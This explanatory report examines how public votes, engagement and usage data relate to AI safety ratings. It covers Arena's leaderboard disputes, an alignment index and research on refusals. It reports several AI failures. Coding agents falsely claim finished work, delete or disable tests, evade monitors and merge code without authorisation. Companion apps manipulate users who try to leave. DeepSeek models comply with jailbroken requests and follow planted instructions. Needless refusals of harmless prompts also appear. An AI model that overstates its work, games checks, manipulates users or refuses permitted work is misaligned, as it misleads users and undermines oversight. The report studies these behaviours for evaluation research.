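Refusing a dangerous request is often a model's safest response, but users rarely vote for it. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined 49,938 comparisons from Arena, where voters write their own prompts. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the answers into five types, and it matched hand-applied labels 88% of the time.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
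|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. Refusals won 11% of votes when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as sensitive or harmful, and 7% when it hadn't. Even when the tool flagged a request for help with illegal activity, refusals lost more often (34%) than they won (15%).

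Refusals are rare enough that this penalty has little effect on a model's overall win rate. After adjusting for which models were competing and how long their answers were, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. A model that refused an extra 1% of prompts would therefore lose only about 0.4 percentage points from its win rate. That could decide a close contest, but a model that writes better answers to the other 99% could easily make up the loss. So an overall vote score contains very little information about safety, and that information is often misleading.

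Voters also respond to how a model refuses. Longer ethical refusals did better in Pasch's data. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. That may work well for many requests, but for a few, such as those about weapons, even general information could help an attacker.

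### What engagement measures miss

Refusals can also affect whether people keep talking to a model. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from 15 models to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user writes again. Because language models generate text partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing these cases approximates a controlled experiment.

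Kireyev could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Unadjusted comparisons can greatly exaggerate this effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. For Koala-13B, an older open model, the raw gap was 21 points, but after adjustment it was about 3 and not clearly different from zero.

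In one dataset, people appeared to write more often after GPT-3.5-turbo refused them. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request. A dashboard that counted messages would have recorded these attempts to get past a safeguard as healthy engagement. The logs came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary consumer apps.

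Apps can also increase engagement by harmful means. Kireyev cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025) in which AI companions kept people chatting by answering their goodbyes with emotionally manipulative replies.

The best-known trial of chatbot use and wellbeing is a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to fare worse on all four measures.

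The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused these problems. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But if two companion apps differ only in how long people use them, a rater has no basis for calling the more popular one safer, because its users could be getting help or replacing friends with software.

### What users do notice

Users prefer true answers to false ones, at least on everyday subjects. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, with AI responses. Some responses were true and some were false, and most participants also saw a few refusals. People rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones on a five-point scale and were more satisfied with them.

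Participants were still more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5. When refusals were infrequent, adding a brief reason raised the score to 1.9, still below that of false answers. The refusals were about a lack of reliable information rather than danger, and participants had not asked the questions themselves. Someone who needed the answer for a medical decision might have been more cautious.

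Nahar and colleagues give some support to both sides. Votes can help separate more accurate models from less accurate ones when every model must answer, but if a model is allowed to admit that it doesn't know, votes can favour a rival that makes something up.

Dissatisfaction can also reveal needless refusals, which are a defect. A model that won't discuss medication doses may leave a carer without information that any pharmacist would provide. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts the moderation tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool will have missed some dangerous requests, but many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. A safety test made up only of dangerous prompts would not detect needless refusals, and a model that refused everything would get full marks.

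Votes can show which refusals annoyed users, but someone must then check whether those refusals were justified, because users may be annoyed either way. *WildReward* (2026), which trains models on users' reactions in real conversations, uses a separate language model to judge whether each refused request was harmful.

### Asking voters about safety

If ordinary votes don't measure safety, a rater could ask people about it directly, as TSArena (The Safety Arena) does. Two models receive the same prompt, designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and visitors vote for the model that handled it better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its 12 categories include jailbreaks, medical misinformation, financial fraud, child safety and self-harm.

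This removes an important bias in Arena, where voters judge answers to their own requests. Someone who asks for a scam letter wants the letter, but a TSArena voter is a bystander who can consider the person receiving it. Hiding the names also makes it harder for a company's reputation to influence the result.

The design has other weaknesses. An early description of the site counted 500 comparisons, or about 42 per category. Even if all 42 compared the same two models, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so a 60–40 split could easily be chance. In practice the votes are spread across models from at least six companies. Each vote also only compares two answers, so a model can win when both give dangerous instructions, and an unsafe model could lead the table.

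TSArena's makers acknowledge that voters may reward a confident refusal over a thoughtful one, and style appears to affect even explicitly ethical judgements. When Zheng and colleagues asked people whether a response was ethically appropriate, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in their answers, while whether the user had good or bad intentions explained only 0.04%.

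Lay voters can probably judge the parts of safety that are visible in a reply, such as whether the model refused, insulted someone, encouraged an obvious crime or lectured a person who had asked a harmless question. They may be better than experts at judging whether a reply to a distressed teenager sounds cold, although a reply can sound kind and still be unsafe.

Most voters can't tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work, or whether a drug dose is slightly too high. Confident but useless instructions may look more dangerous to them than an understated reply that supplies the missing step. Voters also can't see anything that happens outside the two replies. In the simulated booking conversations, the lie looked like good service because the customer couldn't see the failed transaction. Someone comparing single replies also can't tell whether a chatbot targets 2% of its users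 or makes people more dependent over several weeks.

A rater could find out how far to trust such votes by having specialists judge a sample of the same pairs without seeing how the public voted. If lay voters and specialists agreed about harassment but not about medicine, the rater could keep using public votes on harassment and pay doctors to judge the medical answers. TSArena had no expert panels when it was introduced, so nobody could yet say in which of its 12 categories the voters were right.

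## What does Arena's record show about ratings built on user activity?

Arena, whose votes Pasch used to study refusals, ranks AI models by public vote and sells evaluations to the companies that make them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. In October 2026 it also began publishing an alignment score, meant to show how faithfully AI agents carry out their users' work.

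### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, then learns which model wrote each answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. This keeps a company's reputation out of the vote, unless the voter recognises a model by its style.

A simple average of each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model i a strength θi and assumes that

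P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Suppose A has a strength of 1.5, B has 1.0 and C has 0.5. A leads B by 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.607, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.607), or 62%, of its contests with B. B should beat C equally often, and A should beat C 73% of the time, even if no voter has compared A with C. Software finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Arena converts them to a scale like the one used for chess players, on which a gap of 0.5 is about 87 points.

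Having more users or votes doesn't raise a model's score in this formula. Extra votes only make the score more precise. Against equally strong opponents, and ignoring ties, the 95% margin of error is about ±22 points after 1,000 votes and ±7 points after 10,000. The score can still change depending on who votes, because the formula gives each model a single strength for all prompts. If more programmers join the site, models that write good code will rise.

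Arena does not always show every model equally often. In 2025, it gave the top ten models a sampling weight of 3 to make the site more enjoyable, while the best model from each of the top ten companies got a weight of at least 1. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models usually have equal chances of being shown, and a correction stops any remaining differences from biasing the scores. If one pairing appears three times as often as another, each of its votes can count a third as much. Models shown more often still have more conversations with users, and developers can learn from those conversations.

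### Llama 4 and the private tests

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the leaderboard, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. But Meta had entered an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, so people who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one that had earned it. A safety rating could mislead buyers in the same way if a developer submitted a more cautious version than the one it sold.

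Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that Meta had also tested many versions in private. The study covered 2 million contests, which Arena calls battles, and 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers came from several universities and research institutes, and from Cohere, a company that had a commercial interest in the outcome because it enters its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this interest.

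The researchers collected sample battles from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for models with code names. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta models were on the separate image leaderboard. A developer could see how each version scored and release only its favourite, so the public never saw the other results.

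The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to show how much luck can raise a developer's result when it picks its best score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper also examined who receives the data. Proprietary models took part in most of the battles. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while the 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Private testing widened the gap. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

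To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a model several times with the same total amount of data but different shares from Arena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The Arena data did little to improve its performance on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to handle the kinds of prompts that Arena's users write.

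The paper also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. About 64% of the models it had dropped without notice were open. A model that no longer appears in battles keeps a score based on old votes, cast when users may have been asking for different things. The Bradley–Terry model can compare it with newer models only through chains of shared opponents, and those comparisons become less reliable as the prompts change.

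### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It denied having an unstated policy, citing the rules for testing unreleased models that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, published on 1 March 2024. Those rules limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules had probably not made this clear.

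Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that big labs tested more because they built more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This fairly answers the charge that Arena reserved private testing for a few companies, but equal access still favours developers that can afford to train dozens of versions. Academic labs may also not have known that they could test models privately.

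Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies of Aya-Vision overlapped. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore supports the paper's main argument, that a developer who sees both scores can publish the one that is higher by chance, without showing that Arena's scores are unusually unreliable.

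The disagreement about open models is smaller than it looks. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that open models as a whole made up 40.9%. The published paper counts open-weight models (29.7%) separately from open-source models (8.9%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve the experience for users.

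Arena was right to object that a doubled win rate on ArenaHard in the training experiment does not mean a doubled win rate among human voters. ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts, and a language model judges the answers. The paper treats it as a good substitute for human votes because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing different models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts.

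### How much private testing is worth

The two sides disagree most about how many points a developer can gain by testing variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates from simulation that a developer gains about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected in its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The published version of the paper describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry scores, but its results still depend on how much the variants differ.

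Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If s is the standard error of one score, and N equally good variants take the test, the best score will on average be too high by

gain from luck = c(N) · s

where c(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants and 2.2 for 50. With 3,000 votes, s is about 6 points, so the gain from 50 variants is about 14 points. That would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good rival from 50% to 52%. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove the gain, as Arena says.

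But a developer's variants are rarely equally good. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of τ. The developer's winner will then score c(N) · √(τ² + s²) above the average variant, and the part that survives fresh votes is

lasting gain = c(N) · τ² / √(τ² + s²)

With 10 variants, 1,000 votes each and a τ of 20 points, the winner scores about 35 points above the average, and about 27 of those points persist. Arena considers this a benefit because its service helps the developer find its best model. LMArena had already described private testing as a way for companies to learn what to release.

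Arena's argument is reasonable for a ranking of what people like. For safety, the lasting gain is a bigger worry than the lucky one, because the developer has chosen the version that voters liked most, and voters often like flattery and dislike refusals. More votes cannot correct this, since they measure the same preference more precisely. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o when it relied on users' approval.

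### Which rules changed

Arena adopted some of the paper's recommendations, but left selective publication in place.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private result | Developers see private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion | No such rule |
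| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from battles |

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contained both the explicit permission to test several variants and the public list of retired models, which it dates from 15 June 2025. Arena also promised that if more than 10 variants had been in testing at once, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Its current rule is broader and marks any model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't state how many.

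Arena has also closed the gap that Llama 4 exposed, at least for models that join the leaderboard shortly before their public release. Arena's policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires the developer to confirm in writing that such a model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, when Arena tested a public model. The October version no longer includes that permission. The change matters for any score that depends on how a model behaves, because customers may use the model with different instructions.

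Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. So a company can hide a bad result only by testing the model before release.

### A business built on the votes

The founders turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence, in April 2025. They promised a neutral testing ground free from corporate influence, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). They had not fully worked out how to make money, but LMArena expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations to speed up their development. LMArena pledged to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space" when it announced its first large funding round.

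On 16 September 2025, LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI labs, other businesses and developers analysis based on LMArena users' feedback. Arena still rates publicly released models on its leaderboard free of charge.

Arena's business grew quickly. By January 2026 the company had annualised revenue of $30 million, according to the podcast Latent Space. That month it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, Reuters reported. By June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*. In October its valuation rose to $3.1 billion.

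Sacra, which researches private companies, says that customers pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts. Arena's revenue therefore depends on how actively AI labs test and release models, and a few large labs probably supply much of it. Arena also needs visitors, because they produce the votes it sells. Monthly visitors rose from 5 million in January 2026 to 10 million in June.

Large companies already had advantages on Arena in early 2025, before its paid service existed, so revenue can't explain them. Arena gave leading models more battles because visitors enjoyed those models, and large labs made more use of private testing because they had more models to test. The paid service has since given Arena a financial reason to keep these practices.

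### Random assignment in Agent Arena

Arena's newer leaderboards rank models that work as agents, which use tools such as web search and a command line to carry out longer tasks. In Agent Mode, people bring their own work, and the system picks a model at random for each session. Arena explains that it compares each model's average result with a baseline, which is usually the average across all models with equal weight:

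effect of model k = average outcome with k − average outcome across the baseline

Suppose model A succeeds in 70% of its sessions, B in 60% and C in 50%. The baseline weights the three models equally, so it is 60%, and the effects are +10 points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C. If Arena assigned 60% of all sessions to C and 20% each to A and B, the raw average would fall to 56%, but the baseline would stay at 60%. Showing a model more often would therefore not change any model's effect.

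Random assignment in Agent Arena also solves most of the task-mix problem. Over many sessions, each model should get nearly the same mix of tasks, so Arena does not need to adjust for differences between models' users, and it describes no such adjustment.

Some differences can still develop after the assignment, because one session may include several tasks and users choose the later ones after seeing what the model has done. If a model writes a good first version of a program, the user may then give it the harder job of debugging it, while a user who dislikes the first version may leave. Comparing only the first task in each session would avoid this problem but miss the failures that happen later in long jobs.

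Models also join Arena at different times. If users bring more debugging work in November than in June, a new model will face a harder mix of tasks than an older model did. Arena reduces this difference by giving recent sessions more weight. Comparing only sessions from periods when both models were available would remove it.

Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but users' reactions still had 60% of the weight in the first version of Arena's agent leaderboard. That version averaged five signals, three of which depended on users: whether they marked a task as a success, whether they praised the work or complained about it, and whether they accepted corrections. The other two recorded how quickly the agent recovered from command-line errors and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

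An agent can win approval by falsely saying that it has finished, which Arena noticed in its own sessions and called "bluffing". If the user believes the agent and clicks the approval button, the false claim counts as a success. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 69 models and more than a million sessions by 22 November, still includes praise and complaints. Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on the separate measure of task completion. The index can't show how much of the praise came from users who had checked the work.

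### The Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, measures some of what users miss. At launch, it covered 27 models and about 90,000 agent sessions. An AI judge checked the sessions for three types of failure, and people reviewed its work. In one type, deceptive completion, an agent presents unfinished or failed work as a success. This occurred in about 10% of sessions on average, but in 48% of debugging sessions.

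Without random assignment, a model that programmers favoured would look less honest than an equally honest rival, because deceptive completions are more common in debugging. Debugging made up 8.9% of tasks in a one-week sample that Arena published with its agent leaderboard. If it made up the same share of the Index's sessions, it would account for about 43% of all deceptive completions, and the rate of deceptive completions in other work would be about 6%.

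With random assignment, the difference would be much smaller. Ninety thousand sessions divided among 27 models is about 3,300 each. With that many sessions, each model's share of debugging would usually be within one percentage point of the average, and a one-point difference would change its overall rate by about 0.4 points. This assumes that the Index uses the same random assignment as the rest of Agent Arena and that Arena spread the sessions fairly evenly.

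The ranking still depends on the mix of work that Arena's users bring, though a company could not improve its place just by winning customers elsewhere. A buyer who needs an agent mainly for debugging would find separate rates for each kind of work more useful than a single ranking.

The 48% figure depends heavily on what counts as deception. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one case, an agent could not convert a test to a new format, so it deleted the test and reported that the conversion was complete. The two results do not contradict each other, because Zhang counted only severe cases and did not limit the sample to debugging. But a buyer who saw only the 48% figure could get a very different idea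 of how often coding agents deceive people from one who saw only the 2% figure.

Debugging also makes honest errors hard to separate from deception. An agent may fix one cause of a bug, run a test that passes, and report the bug fixed while a second cause remains. If the judge labels every false report of success as deceptive, the Index partly measures ability. But if the judge requires evidence that the agent knew the work was incomplete, it will miss cases where the agent knew but left no trace of it.

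The judge's mistakes can affect the ranking too. Suppose it detects 90% of deceptive completions and wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions. A model with a true rate of 10% would appear to have a rate of 13.5%, and a model with a true rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 6.7%, so a fivefold difference would look about twofold. Human reviewers can estimate these error rates if they check a random sample that includes sessions the judge did not flag. If they check only the flagged sessions, they can remove false alarms but will not find the failures the judge missed.

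Even so, the judge removes a serious weakness of voting, which is that users may praise an agent for a repair that never happened. The judge has access to the session, so it can compare the agent's claim with its actions. Arena lists the Index separately from its coding, work and chat rankings, so readers can see whether a model that users like also tends to mislead them.

However, the Index covers only a small part of safety. It measures failures that arise during ordinary work on Arena, and most people doing that work have no reason to ask for help with a chemical weapon. A model could therefore rank first on the Index and still give dangerous help to the few who ask for it. Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological misuse measure that risk much more directly.

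Private testing could also affect the Index if Arena let developers compare the alignment scores of several unreleased variants and release the one that scored highest, perhaps by luck. Scoring the released model only on sessions after its release would correct this. If the developer also received the conversations, it could train the model to be more honest, or to avoid only the kinds of false claim that the judge recognises.

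### What separates customers from scores

Arena protects against favouring customers mainly through its voting and calculations. Voters don't see the models' names, and Arena applies the same formula to every model. It publishes its ranking code and has kept a public log of changes to its method since July 2025. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but they can't reproduce every score because Arena releases only part of its data. They also can't see the private results.

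Arena's leaderboard policy has no rule on paying customers. It doesn't bar staff who sell evaluations from helping decide which models to show, retire or test, and it doesn't require Arena to disclose which ranked companies are clients. Arena may have internal rules about this, but readers of its rankings can't tell whether such rules exist or how well they work.

Arena is more likely to avoid reforms that would cost it money than to change a score for a customer, which none of the published criticism shows it has done. If customers pay by volume, limiting each developer to three private variants would probably reduce Arena's revenue, and so would requiring every private result to be made public, because companies might then test fewer models.

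## When does usage data belong in a judgement of safety?

A regulator who can investigate only one AI system this year needs to know how many people use each system. A rating without usage data would not help the regulator choose, which is the best argument against excluding such data completely.

### Expected harm

The harm that a system is likely to do is roughly

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

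Suppose system A fails dangerously once in 10,000 sessions and handles 100 million sessions a year. System B fails five times as often per session but handles only 1 million sessions a year, and its failures are equally severe. A then has 10,000 dangerous failures a year and B has 500. A regulator who could halve one system's failure rate would prevent 5,000 failures a year by choosing A and 250 by choosing B.

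But if the regulator concluded from these totals that B was safer and moved all of A's users to it, their 100 million sessions would produce 50,000 failures instead of 10,000. The totals show where harm is happening now, but a buyer can't use them to choose between the systems, because the buyer's sessions would fail five times as often with B.

The formula also treats all sessions as alike. A fuller version adds up the harm from each kind of task k:

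expected harm = N · Σ qₖ · pₖ · sₖ

Here N is the number of sessions, qₖ is the share that involve task k, pₖ is the failure rate on that task and sₖ is the severity of a failure. Usage data supply N and q. Tests can estimate p, and people have to judge s. If a system's users mostly want recipes, its expected harm will be low even if it treats suicidal people badly. That is a fair estimate of the harm it does today, but a clinic considering buying the system needs to know p for its own patients.

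Exposure is a poor guide to some of the worst harms. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs only one system that will help, and that system could have very few other users. Other harms can grow faster than exposure. If most banks rely on the same model, one fault could hit them all at once, leaving none able to cover for the others. The calculation works best for fairly common failures that happen independently, such as bad medical advice.

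### User thresholds in law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, how closely an online service is supervised already depends on how many people use it. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Once the European Commission designates such a service, its owner must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data.

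Chatbots can reach this size. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began to assess whether the law's strictest rules should apply. Lawmakers wrote those rules for platforms and search engines, so it was unclear how much of a chatbot they would cover.

The EU's AI Act relies more on capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself: its parameters, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and results on capability tests. The other two, its number of registered end-users and its impact on the EU market, concern its reach. The Act presumes that this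 impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Developers of designated models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026.

Under both laws, having more users can give a company more duties but doesn't help it meet them. A popularity term in a composite score usually does the opposite, by counting a large customer base as a reason for trust.

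User thresholds have gaps. A service with 44 million monthly users is exempt from the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act however dangerous it is, and someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts as much as someone who talks to it all night. The AI Act partly closes the first gap, because a capable model can qualify for stricter rules even if it has no users.

### Adoption and security in the DeepSeek evaluation

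Governments can also publish adoption figures next to test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in September 2025 when it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

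CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. It kept this figure separate from the security results, so readers could see both that the models had weak security and that downloads were rising.

However, the download figure can't be used to calculate harm. A 1,000% rise means downloads grew elevenfold, but downloads don't measure how many sessions people held. One downloaded copy may sit unused or serve a million customers, and people who use DeepSeek's own app don't download a model.

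The 94% also applies only to malicious requests that come with a jailbreak. Suppose such requests make up one session in 100,000. A system with 100 million sessions would receive 1,000 of them and comply with 940, or 80 at the American models' rate. The size of the harm depends heavily on the share of malicious sessions, which CAISI did not report.

CAISI also had a political reason to draw attention to adoption. The Trump administration had directed the agency in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the growth in downloads made the security results seem more urgent. The test results don't depend on that motive, but they are more than a year old and don't cover DeepSeek's current models.

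### What real sessions reveal

Conversation logs can be used to measure exposure, but they also contain actual failures, including ones that nobody thought to test for. In work for Transluce, Zhang studied real coding sessions partly because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

The study measured overselling success, as when an agent calls unfinished work complete or hides errors. It also measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others quietly disabled a test after reasoning that they shouldn't.

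A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric. Claude Fable had drafted the rubric from examples, and the researchers had revised it. The judge recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that judgement was a close call and whether the case was severe. To count as severe, the behaviour had to be blatant and persistent, show signs of malicious intent or have serious consequences, such as damage that was hard to undo. The researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the rates of severe cases may be too low.

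The sessions came from two sources: a public dataset called SWE-chat and Transluce's own work.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline rate of around 2% for each behaviour therefore describes only the public sessions. The difference between the two sources is far too large to be due to chance. If Transluce's sessions contained no severe monitor evasion, the upper limit on its rate there would be about 0.08% by the 3/n rule. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or how closely people supervised the agents, and the published rates don't separate these explanations.

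A million sessions like those in SWE-chat would include about 18,000 severe cases of overselling, while a million sessions like Transluce's would include about 1,000. Anyone who estimates total harm by multiplying a failure rate by a company's session count therefore needs to know whether the rate came from users similar to the company's.

Zhang also warns against using the results to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random part of the data. Arena avoids this problem in its agent leaderboards by assigning models to sessions at random, but most logs come from people who chose their own model. A rater can still use such logs to find a failure, then write a test for it and run that test on every system.

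Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) examines the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It warns that differences between editions reflect changes in who was using Claude as well as changes in the model. If a company's failure rate falls after a new release, the cause could be a change in the model or a change in who uses it.

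Real sessions can also show how serious an AI's errors could be. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot programme, Stanford researchers studied a sample of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that more than half involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves, so a tester relying on that research could have assumed that most errors would be harmless.

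### Who controls the logs

The main objection to using conversation logs is that AI companies own most of them and choose what to release. *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Reuel and Shayne Longpre led the AI Observatory, a public project that tries to provide such a source. *The AI Observatory*, their 2026 paper with colleagues, combines seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. These contain 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. They found that one AI company's filter would have removed nearly 48% of the conversations.

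A filter this broad could greatly distort a published harm rate. Suppose 0.5% of the conversations a company keeps are harmful, compared with 2% of those it removes. The company would report 0.5%, but the rate across all conversations would be about 1.2%. If the removed conversations were safer than the rest, the filter would make the system look worse than it was.

Companies can have good reasons to filter. Anthropic's first study for its Economic Index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched conversations to job categories from the US Department of Labor. A conversation about loneliness has no obvious place in a study of work, but it matters a great deal to someone studying emotional dependence on chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticizes recent reports from AI companies for not mentioning erotic or pornographic content.

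Independent researchers remove such material too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked for failures in WildChat but first excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, along with those the chatbot had immediately refused. These exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary failures. But a safety rater who reused the results would learn nothing from them about jailbreaks, and would be wrong to treat the absence of jailbreaks as evidence of safety.

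The Observatory's own data can't establish how common a harm is. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear only two or three times in the whole collection. The average model has about 470 conversations, so even if none of them contained a failure, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

The people in public datasets may also be unusual. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained software to guess which of seven public datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. Suh and Chang then selected conversations from pairs of datasets so that both had the same mix of topics, purposes and follow-up requests, using the Observatory's categories. This reduced accuracy by only 1 to 6 points across the stages of matching. With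 all the categories and conversation lengths matched, accuracy was still between 75% and 83%, against 50% by chance.

A rater can't make a public dataset representative just by adjusting its task mix, because people who ask for the same kind of help can differ in ways the task categories don't capture.

Anthropic similarly criticises public datasets, saying they lean towards casual use. Its pilot was an attempt to give outsiders better data, though Anthropic does not discuss the Observatory's filter result in its post on the pilot. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

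The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and software grouped the open-ended answers into clusters. The researchers received only descriptions of the clusters and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also describes several limits that matter for safety:

- Anthropic left out its business customers and everyone who reached Claude through its programming interface.
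- It redacted or removed clusters that covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study, mainly because they described how users got past safeguards.
- It dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy.

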